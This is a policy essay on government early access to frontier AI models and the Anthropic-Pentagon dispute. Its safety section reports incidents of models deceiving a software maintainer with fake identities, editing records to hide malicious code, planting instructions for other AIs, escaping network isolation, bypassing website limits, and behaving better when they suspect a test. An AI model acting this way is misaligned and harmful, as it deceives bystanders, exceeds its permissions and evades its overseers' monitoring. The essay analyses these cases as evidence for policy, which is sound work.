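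Finding and patching software vulnerabilities was the main public justification in 2026. Michael said the use for Mythos across the government was "to find and patch your vulnerabilities", and that the Pentagon would do the same with OpenAI's models. In the executive order, the White House called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. It also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

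Those institutions are on the list because an attacker can do great damage without touching a government computer. During the Biden administration, Chinese hackers broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. Michael himself said that hardening systems fell to "the country, not just the government". The defensive argument therefore supports giving models to defenders first, and most defenders work for companies. If an agency kept a model to itself for a month, other defenders would lose a month of their head start in patching their systems.

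The offensive version of the argument concerns other countries' networks, such as those the NSA has been testing Mythos against. A recently departed senior official told Sanger and colleagues that shutting down the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Kosiba also described AI as changing both offensive and defensive warfare.

Early access has a different value for offense. A flaw in a foreign network is useful to an attacker only until somebody fixes it, so the fewer people who have the model, the longer its discoveries stay useful. The offensive argument therefore supports giving the government priority over everyone else, including American companies, and the defensive one doesn't. Offense and defense can also conflict. If the NSA finds a flaw in software that both Americans and Chinese use, a patch protects both, while keeping the flaw secret leaves both exposed.

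The offensive version of the argument also needs a stronger value judgment. Almost everyone wants the power grid to be secure, but whether the United States should be able to break into more foreign networks depends on what one expects it to do there. The executive order focuses almost entirely on defense, though the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as a strategic asset as well as a new means of attack. Someone can therefore accept the order's reasoning without accepting the case for the NSA's other tests.

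### The undisclosed-models loophole

All these policies apply to models that a company has released or plans to release. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), argues that this leaves out the most powerful models. AFPI also backed the government in the Anthropic case.

AFPI's argument begins with two government measures from June 2026. The executive order offers early access to models that developers plan to give to outside partners. The export-control order of June 12 followed a demonstration that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and it named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither measure clearly covers undisclosed models, which AFPI estimates were about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. Before releasing a model, engineers need time to train it to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it at important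 tasks. Meanwhile, the developer's staff use it for AI research, which helps produce the next model. AFPI calls the lack of rules for this period the "undisclosed-models loophole".

One of its examples is weaker than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. This shows that release can lag, but officials could learn about o3 from the news as soon as it was announced. A better example is a reported successor to Mythos that finished training in late June 2026 without facing the export controls.

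AFPI sees four problems. The first is that the government can remain unaware of a new capability, especially in hacking, after thousands of employees have begun using it. The government also has no view into some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and has never released a model.

The second problem is theft. If a foreign state stole an undisclosed model, it could have better hacking tools than the agencies and companies that defend American networks. If American labs really were six months ahead, a two-month wait would not by itself let China overtake American agencies, but a theft could put China ahead immediately. Government access wouldn't prevent the theft, but it would let defenders prepare with the same model.

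The third is misuse by staff, who typically have unrestricted access to the newest models. AFPI worries especially about employees acting for Beijing. It says more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that "perhaps as much as 50%" of all researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. Unless foreigners far outnumber Americans, the second figure would make nearly every foreign researcher Chinese, so it is best read as an upper limit. AFPI cites no case of an employee misusing an undisclosed model in this way. Even if the danger is as large as AFPI fears, giving the NSA a copy of the model would do little to stop the employee. Vetting and internal limits on access would address the danger more directly.

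The fourth problem is that controls on older models don't cover newer ones. A foreign employee barred from Mythos 5 could have used a more capable successor. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by writing an order to cover successors and equivalents.

AFPI then gives three options:

- **Extend the voluntary framework.** The executive order already lets developers ask officials whether models "under development" pass the hacking threshold. AFPI would have the agencies read this as including access to undisclosed models. It is the smallest change, but a company such as Safe Superintelligence could still decline to take part.
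- **Require access.** The president could compel top companies to submit models above the threshold, or likely to be above it, to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies. This would reach the companies that don't volunteer, at the price of turning a voluntary arrangement into a duty.
- **Require or invite reports.** Companies would report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best undisclosed models. The reports could give test scores, the computing power devoted to internal use, and known security weaknesses. Officials would know more, but would have no model with which to patch anything.

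In each case, AFPI wants the duty to begin when a model matches or beats the company's best existing model on the classified tests, whatever its stage of development. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty by altering a model slightly or saying it never meant to release that version.

### Knowing first and using first

AFPI's final recommendation is that the government needs "visibility, and probably access". AFPI's strongest evidence is about what officials don't know, which supports visibility more than access. The case for the government using a model needs different premises from the case for it learning what the model can do.

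| Premise | Needed for knowing first? | Needed for using first? |
|---|---|---|
| A new model may have abilities that endanger the country | Yes | No |
| Officials can do something useful with an early warning | Yes | No |
| The model does an agency's work better than the one it has | No | Yes |
| The model is reliable enough for that work | No | Yes |
| The agency can put it into service before the head start ends | No | Yes |
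| The agency's gain outweighs the cost to users who must wait | No | Yes |

A small team of testers may be enough for the first aim. The second requires cleared networks, trained staff and a model that works in daily use. A model's dangers can be a good reason to tell officials about it, but not to deploy it. If a model tends to stray from its assigned task, for example, the government should hear about it early but perhaps wait to use it, or not use it at all.

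Some of Trump's supporters have asked for the government to review the most powerful models before release, for reasons that have little to do with military use. In May 2026, more than 60 people affiliated with him, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged the White House to require such a review. They were concerned that "unelected elites" could have undue control over AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

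Competition with China can even be an argument against letting the government see models first. That same month, Trump scrapped a draft executive order that would have required companies to submit their models for a safety review. According to Sanger and colleagues, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had run the administration's AI policy, helped persuade him that the 90-day requirement was too strict and would give Chinese competitors an advantage.

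## The safety case for holding a model back from government

Defenders of withholding dispute the assumption, made by people who want agencies to get the best models first, that a stronger model makes its user stronger. They argue that this is false for some models and some jobs, because a model may act outside its task, deceive the people running it, or follow instructions planted by an enemy. Such a model is a liability in military use, and a country that deploys it early may end up weaker than one that waits.

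The strength of the safety case for holding a model back depends on the task. Suppose that each time an agency uses a model for a task, the model provides G more value than its substitute but adds a probability p of a failure that does harm C. The agency benefits only if p × C is less than G. When an analyst wants a summary of a foreign newspaper, C is small, so even an unreliable model is useful. When an agent holds passwords to a weapons network, C can be so large that one failure in 10,000 runs is too many. A model may therefore be safe enough for one office but not another, and holding it back helps only if the substitute is safer.

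The expected harm could be large because the model might misbehave on its own, an insider might misuse it, or an outsider might steal or sabotage it. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 concerns models misbehaving on their own.

### The AI Security Institute's test in July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking challenge inside a simulated network, in 122 runs. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most that each model could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across 10 of the runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one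 of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their combined 44.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI said that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the attempt from succeeding.

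Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it did so to finish a hard task. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules, but in others the agent misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed.

AISI stresses that the public never gets a model in this configuration, but a hacking agency might want something close to it. An offensive operation needs a network connection and a model willing to write attack code, and Anthropic already builds government models that refuse less. The test therefore resembles some of the NSA's possible uses of Mythos more than anything a civilian does with Claude. It is much weaker evidence about government uses such as logistics or translation. AISI also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, an instruction that a careful operator would include.

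### Would clearer instructions have stopped it?

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in October, partly answers this. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. An agent on a long job periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the attack.

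After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks, so an agency should include one, but twelve percent is still far too high for an agent with access to anything important. Questioning a model is also an unreliable way to vet it, because its answers may not match its actions. An agency could have asked Mythos 5 about the limits of its mission, received correct answers, and then seen it violate those limits. Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

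Järviniemi and colleagues also studied how Mythos 5 justified its actions. The model often took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training for task completion causes it, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

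A supervisor who reads an agent's reasoning may accept its excuse that it was only in a simulation. The researchers note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company for this reason. This is a particular problem for armed forces, which design exercises to look like real operations. Some models have written that they were in a simulation when they were in ordinary use, and a model that mistakes an operation for an exercise could act as if the people affected were not real.

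### Do later models behave better?

The same researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at the reasons for stopping short that appeared in the models' written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
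| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is the best evidence for a short delay. If the improvement is real, an agency that skipped one version would have avoided almost the whole problem. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the fall came from real improvement or from suspicion of a test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used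 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation matters.

GPT-6 Astra's result, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack a real network, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, since the model stopped mainly because of practical obstacles. All these rates come from scenarios in which earlier attempts at the challenge had already failed, so routine work is unlikely to produce the same rates.

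The table is also relevant to the ban on Anthropic's products, because an agency that replaced Mythos 5 with GPT-6 Astra would still have had a model with this fault. Even after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment results, customers were left with models that had similar flaws.

Supporters of early access reply, correctly, that agencies can do this testing themselves. AISI, a government body, found a serious fault that the developer had not eliminated. Its experience also shows how such testing can go wrong. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. No system monitored the evaluation as it ran. General security monitoring flagged the behavior on July 28, three days after it began, and staff then shut everything down within an hour.

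Test awareness is the harder problem for this reply because it weakens any test, whoever runs it. But since that includes the developer's own tests, it gives no reason to trust a company's judgment of readiness over that of an agency, which at least knows how it intends to use the model.

Another reply is that Trump already required robust and controllable systems in NSPM-11, which should stop agencies from deploying a model like Mythos 5 carelessly. Anyone who makes this reply concedes the main premise of the safety case, that some models are not fit for some government work. The reply also leaves open how to establish that a given model is fit. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but admits that such arguments will be difficult to make as rigorous as those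 in aviation or nuclear power. An agency can refuse to deploy a model until it has such evidence, but a 30-day deployment target will tempt it to accept less.

### Websites run by American agencies

The AISI runs were hacking contests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less serious failures in a wider range of settings. During evaluations and the company's internal use, Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and evaded the limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

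Here the model's behavior affected the government, which can happen to an agency whether or not it uses the model. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than its earlier security incidents. Still, a model that works around a restriction on a public website might do the same inside a government network, where restrictions often control who may see what. The cases make that a reasonable worry but don't show how often it would happen. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

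### Isolation and OpenAI's September pause

An agency could also run a model without access to outside networks. OpenAI tried this in a training run where a research model was supposed to practice search tasks on a stored copy of the web, but on September 20 the model found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

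OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company acknowledged that its safety case had assumed the model could not get online. It was OpenAI's second such pause, and Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades after the previous incident had not been enough. The pause ended on October 1, and OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

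The incident is weak evidence of how a finished model would behave for a customer, because models in development may not have completed their safety training, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The lesson about containment does apply to government. An expert developer with every reason to be careful had a flaw in its isolation and another in its shutdown system. When OpenAI later set its own models to attack the defenses, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

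A classified network with no internet connection is a stronger barrier than a filter, and it largely addresses the safety concern for analysis and planning. A model there could still damage or misread what is on the network, but it couldn't seek out and deceive a software maintainer. Isolation helps much less with hacking, the use for which the government most wanted Mythos, because an agent that probes a foreign network has to be connected to it.

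Human error can also undo isolation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured setup had connected them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox software. A more disciplined agency might have avoided all four incidents, though perhaps not if it were working with several contractors under a deadline.

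Anthropic also took a long time to find the incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one from January 2026. The company discovered that incident in August, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a tiny proportion, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) warned of "serious implications for America's national security" if breaches had gone undetected for months. An undetected intrusion by a military agent could be worse, because the affected foreign government might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

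### Has the company already accepted the risk?

If a company's own staff use a model every day, critics can fairly ask why the NSA's staff cannot. Some of the risk is the same in both places, and a company that accepts that risk to speed up its research has weak grounds for stopping an agency from accepting it for national defense.

The companies have limited the risk they accept, however. OpenAI paused its own work in September. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after its July disclosures, and briefly paused its in-house tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The stakes also differ between developers and government. Engineers who know the model can usually stop a coding agent that misbehaves at a developer and repair the damage. If an agent misbehaves during an operation against a foreign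 power, the people using it may not know its quirks, and the other side may respond before they can explain what happened.

This reply is therefore strongest against a company that refuses even low-stakes uses, such as reviewing an agency's own code, while its engineers use the same model for the same work. It is weak against a company that refuses to let the model choose targets, because no developer uses its own models for that.

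### Models in military decisions

None of the incidents above took place in a military deployment, and hacking challenges are a poor guide to judgment in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested that judgment more directly by having five language models play simulated nations that could negotiate, arm themselves or attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to fall into arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

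Those models are now several generations old, so the results don't show what a current model would do. The study also had no officers to overrule the models, while real commanders would presumably treat a model's suggestion as one input among several. The study is therefore more relevant to an autonomous system than to an adviser. It fits Dario Amodei's narrow claim about autonomous weapons but doesn't support keeping Claude away from planners altogether.

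### Insiders

A disloyal employee can do more harm with a model that always obeys than with one that sometimes refuses. The America First Policy Institute raised this concern about AI company staff, but it also applies to government agencies. In 2017 WikiLeaks published hacking tools that Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had taken from the agency. With a model like Mythos, an insider could make new tools as well as steal existing ones, and would need less skill to do it.

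Most government staff with access to secrets have passed background checks that few company engineers face, so a model isn't obviously at greater risk of misuse at the NSA than at its developer. The risk still grows with the number of users, which is already very large on GenAI.mil, and depends heavily on who monitors them. When the developer runs the service, its filters and logs add a second check on rogue users, but an agency running a local copy with few refusals has to stop them on its own.

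None of the incidents of 2026 described above involved an insider. The mechanism is a good reason to limit a dangerous model to a small group and record its use, as agencies already do with other sensitive tools. It is a weak reason to deny them the model entirely. (Whether officials acting under orders might misuse a model is a separate question, about who should set the limits on surveillance and weapons.)

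### Theft and sabotage

Anyone who steals a model's weights can keep using the model indefinitely. If each organization holding a copy had an independent 5% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 5% with one holder and about 19% with four. These figures are only illustrative, because real holders differ in security and a thief will choose the weakest. Adding a careless contractor may therefore raise the total risk far more than adding a well-guarded classified facility, which may raise it only slightly.

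Spy agencies have lost powerful tools before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and other attackers built one of them into WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals. A stolen frontier model could help China more than any single hacking tool.

This is a strong argument against handing over weights, which few officials have asked for. It applies much less to a service that the developer runs, though a rival can copy some of a model's ability by distillation without obtaining the weights. A copy on a classified network falls between the two.

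An attacker can sabotage a model without stealing it, by hiding instructions in a document or piece of code that the model may read. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 itself tried this, planting instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up. Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed because much of what they read comes from their adversaries. An officer in Beijing who suspected that American analysts used a certain model could hide instructions in messages meant to be intercepted. Delaying deployment reduces this danger only if someone uses the time to make the model more resistant to such instructions.

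Defenders can reply that they can't prepare for attacks by capable agents if they have never seen one at work, and that China may eventually field such agents whatever American companies do. The other mechanisms don't weaken this reply much. The AISI incident supports it, because the British government and the owners of the affected systems learned about a kind of attack that AISI had never seen before. But AISI learned this by testing the model, without relying on it for any government work.

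## Whether the company or the state should set limits on use

Even if AI models never misbehaved, someone would still have to decide what a government may do with them. Improving the models would settle only half of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Dario Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable, an objection that weakens as models improve. But he also opposed mass surveillance of Americans, because AI would be good at it.

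### The state's claim to decide

The Pentagon's case begins with accountability. Americans elect the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and both answer for what the military does, whereas nobody votes for the head of an AI company. In NSPM-11, Trump traced the public's trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process to the people on a mission. A contract term that forbids a lawful operation lets a company outside that chain stop it. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Fortune (2026).

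Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, compares AI to aircraft. "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to," he said in a podcast interview quoted by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. The comparison works against Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, which, like a rule about where to fly, restricts what the customer uses the product for. It doesn't work against Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons, which is like the limits aircraft makers state on how fast and how heavily loaded a plane can safely fly.

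CDR Salamander, a blogger who once planned operations for the NATO-led force in Kabul, compares AI companies' limits on use to the limits each country put on its troops there. A planner might have 2,500 coalition soldiers in a district but be able to send only 100 into combat. An officer with several AI suppliers, each with its own moral code, would face a similar problem. The coalition still took the troops, presumably because restricted help was better than none.

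Michael's best-known example is a missile attack. In early December 2025 he asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that Anthropic's models could help stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei's answer outraged him. In Michael's later telling, the military had two minutes to shoot down a Chinese missile and Anthropic's answer was "call me". He acknowledged that Anthropic denies this, but said 20 people were listening. His example included "a guy with a joystick", so it may not have involved a fully autonomous weapon, but an officer with two minutes can't stop to work that out. A clause exempting missile defense would have solved this case, but not other cases that nobody had foreseen.

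Michael also complained of "25 pages of restrictions" in the contract he inherited, including a ban on battlefield management. Those restrictions better explain his anger than the collapse of the talks, because by then Anthropic was insisting on only two limits.

A commander also needs to know that a tool will work. Michael recalled asking himself, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight, according to Fortune (2026). The worry was reasonable because Claude was, until recently, the only AI model authorized for classified settings. Dropping Anthropic's two clauses would not have made Claude less likely to crash or refuse, but a second supplier would have given commanders a fallback in either case.

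### The company's claim to refuse

Both leading companies concede that the government decides on individual operations. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether a particular strike was good, as quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. Anthropic claims only the right to exclude whole categories of use in advance.

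A seller can normally choose its terms. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, calls "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language and notes that Anthropic was willing to continue under its existing contract or let the Pentagon end it. The courts have not decided which side has the better policy, and Judge Rita Lin said that this was not her role, according to Techyes' *Anthropic dod pentagon lawsuit supply chain risk injunction* (2026). Even if a company has the right to refuse, refusing may be unwise, and it is harder to defend if no other company's product is as good.

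Anthropic argues that legality is too weak a standard for surveillance. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, and no agency has enough analysts to study everyone's. A model could combine the records into a picture of each person's life for the whole population.

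The talks reportedly broke down over commercial bulk data on Americans. The government wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of this data, according to a New York Times story cited by Scott, who directs the surveillance oversight program at the privacy group EPIC. Anthropic had already agreed to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law behind much of the agency's eavesdropping, according to The Spokesman-Review. The company accepted surveillance under a law that has its own court but refused the analysis of commercial data, which few rules cover. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups supported Anthropic in a brief, arguing that privacy laws "lag decades behind the technology", as quoted in MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026).

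The government has a serious reply, since its task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind without open-source data about adversaries. Commercial data may well contain traces of foreign agents in the United States, and Amodei says he supports lawful counterintelligence. The two sides therefore need to distinguish searching the data for a spy from profiling everyone in it, which a ban on "mass" surveillance doesn't do. Even a supporter of the company's lawsuit, writing in Lawfare, advised Anthropic that its red lines "need some refinement".

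Amodei's claim about weapons was more limited. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defense but that today's models are not reliable enough for them. He had offered joint research to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted. The Pentagon can answer that its own Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of such weapons before deployment. The developer knows how its model tends to fail, which is a good reason to involve it in testing. But the military knows the weapon and the battlefield, so the case for giving the developer the final decision is weaker.

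Amodei added that "to our knowledge" the two exceptions had "not been a barrier" to the military's adoption of Claude. This is limited evidence, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model, and a planner who dropped an idea because of the terms had no reason to tell the company. Still, Michael's missile and drone examples are hypothetical. A real mission hindered by the terms would have supported his case better, unless it was classified. If the limits had not hindered the military so far, the Pentagon had no urgent need to remove them and Anthropic had prevented little by keeping them, so both were bargaining over future uses.

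### The emails about "all lawful uses"

Emails between Amodei and Michael became public in the litigation at the end of June. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei consistently ruled out the same two uses, while the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses". On February 15, twelve days before the deadline, Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent may have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

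Amodei refused the phrase because American law permits domestic surveillance that he wanted to exclude. In the final week, the Pentagon offered terms that included some of Anthropic's language on surveillance and autonomy, according to an anonymous source in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. But such language settles little if another clause permits every lawful use and the contract doesn't specify which clause prevails.

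Michael put his position more starkly in September. He wanted the department to use software "in an unconstrained way" for anything lawful, and suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). His faith in the market is harder to reconcile with his treatment of Anthropic, since suppliers in a free market can refuse to sell for certain uses.

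### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its deal for classified work on the day of Anthropic's deadline and published some of the clauses, which differ in several ways from what Anthropic wanted.

| Issue | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance; no analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data |
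| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, at present | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | Contract and, by Fortune's account, safeguards built into Claude | Contract, cloud-only service, OpenAI's filters and cleared staff |
| NSA | Could use Claude on FISA material | Excluded without a new agreement |

OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But the contract is weaker than OpenAI's stated red line against directing autonomous weapons, because its weapons clause permits a weapon to act without human control if Pentagon policy does. OpenAI says later changes in policy won't matter, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood in February. The published text cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about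 human control gives no date. This could matter because in June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

OpenAI also relies on a technical safeguard. It argues that a cloud-only service rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had considered the same safeguard and judged it inadequate, and argues that the server's location is irrelevant if the model makes the battlefield decisions. A cloud model could choose targets for a connected drone, though it couldn't steer one that had lost its connection.

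OpenAI may have obtained the limits on surveillance that Anthropic could not. An amendment to its contract, announced on March 2, forbids intentional tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. But a former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Agencies often collect Americans' messages incidentally while watching foreigners, so the ban may leave out a great deal of surveillance. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, though Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded.

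The deal also weakens part of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems and can update the filters while the Pentagon is using the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built its two limits into Claude as well as into the contract, although Lin's order treats them as purely contractual. Either way, Anthropic could not change the model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Michael's fear that a guardrail might trip unexpectedly during a battle therefore applies at least as much to OpenAI's arrangement. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more. It may also have found OpenAI's surveillance terms easier to accept because, by OpenAI's account, the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and so could agree to the terms without conceding any authority to the company.

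The Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. The Intercept obtained a disputed document, which OpenAI calls a rejected draft, that describes "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security as having "minimal refusal rates". A Pentagon spokesman said no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The government redacted the entire text of the section on these models in the February 27 agreement. Biddle reports that it also redacted a section called "System Oversight", so outsiders cannot check how much control OpenAI has. The released Google and xAI papers contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

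The military has an ordinary reason to want fewer refusals, since an officer's lawful job can include ranking targets for drone strikes, which the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to do. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. If the model almost never refuses and the contract allows everything lawful, the law is the only check left, and it works only if someone discovers violations.

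### The June memorandum's terms for vendors

Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in the White House memorandum. Agencies must ensure that no vendor can "prevent use of" a system that personnel depend on, disable it or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule covers what a vendor could do, a promise never to interfere would not satisfy it. Under a strict reading, the rule is a problem for OpenAI's cloud service, since whoever runs a service can usually switch it off. Claude fits the rule better because Anthropic could not access it once the Pentagon had deployed it. The rule's effect depends largely on whether "prevent use of" covers a ban in a contract as well as a technical block, and on whether an agency can comply by approving a vendor's filters in advance.

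The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes work they do as subcontractors. An agency may terminate for convenience, which requires no fault, or for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads the instruction as aimed at AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. On that reading, an agency might end a contract over terms it had signed.

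Agencies can grant waivers of up to one year for testing, sharing intelligence about threats, or other critical work. They must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. An agency could therefore keep a model it badly needed, but a supplier that depended on a temporary exception would be in a weak position to negotiate.

The memorandum also limits the government by forbidding "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and making commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. These limits do not address Amodei's concern, which was about lawful surveillance. Trump also rescinded a Biden-era memorandum whose accompanying framework had prohibited some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny for others, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). He thus told companies to rely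 on the state's limits while removing some of them. Supporters can fairly reply that an elected president is entitled to replace a predecessor's policies, but that is also why a company might want contractual limits that don't change with each administration.

### Concentrated power

Amodei's concern about surveillance is part of a larger fear of what a government could do with a powerful model that always obeys. In a January essay, he imagined an AI that reads billions of conversations to "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company's AI tech* (2026). Repression has usually required many informers, clerks and police officers, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. A government with an obedient model would need far fewer of them. If only the government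 had the strongest models, the courts, reporters and opposition parties that are supposed to watch it would have weaker tools. American policy is still far from such exclusive access, since it gives the government a head start of at most 30 days on some models.

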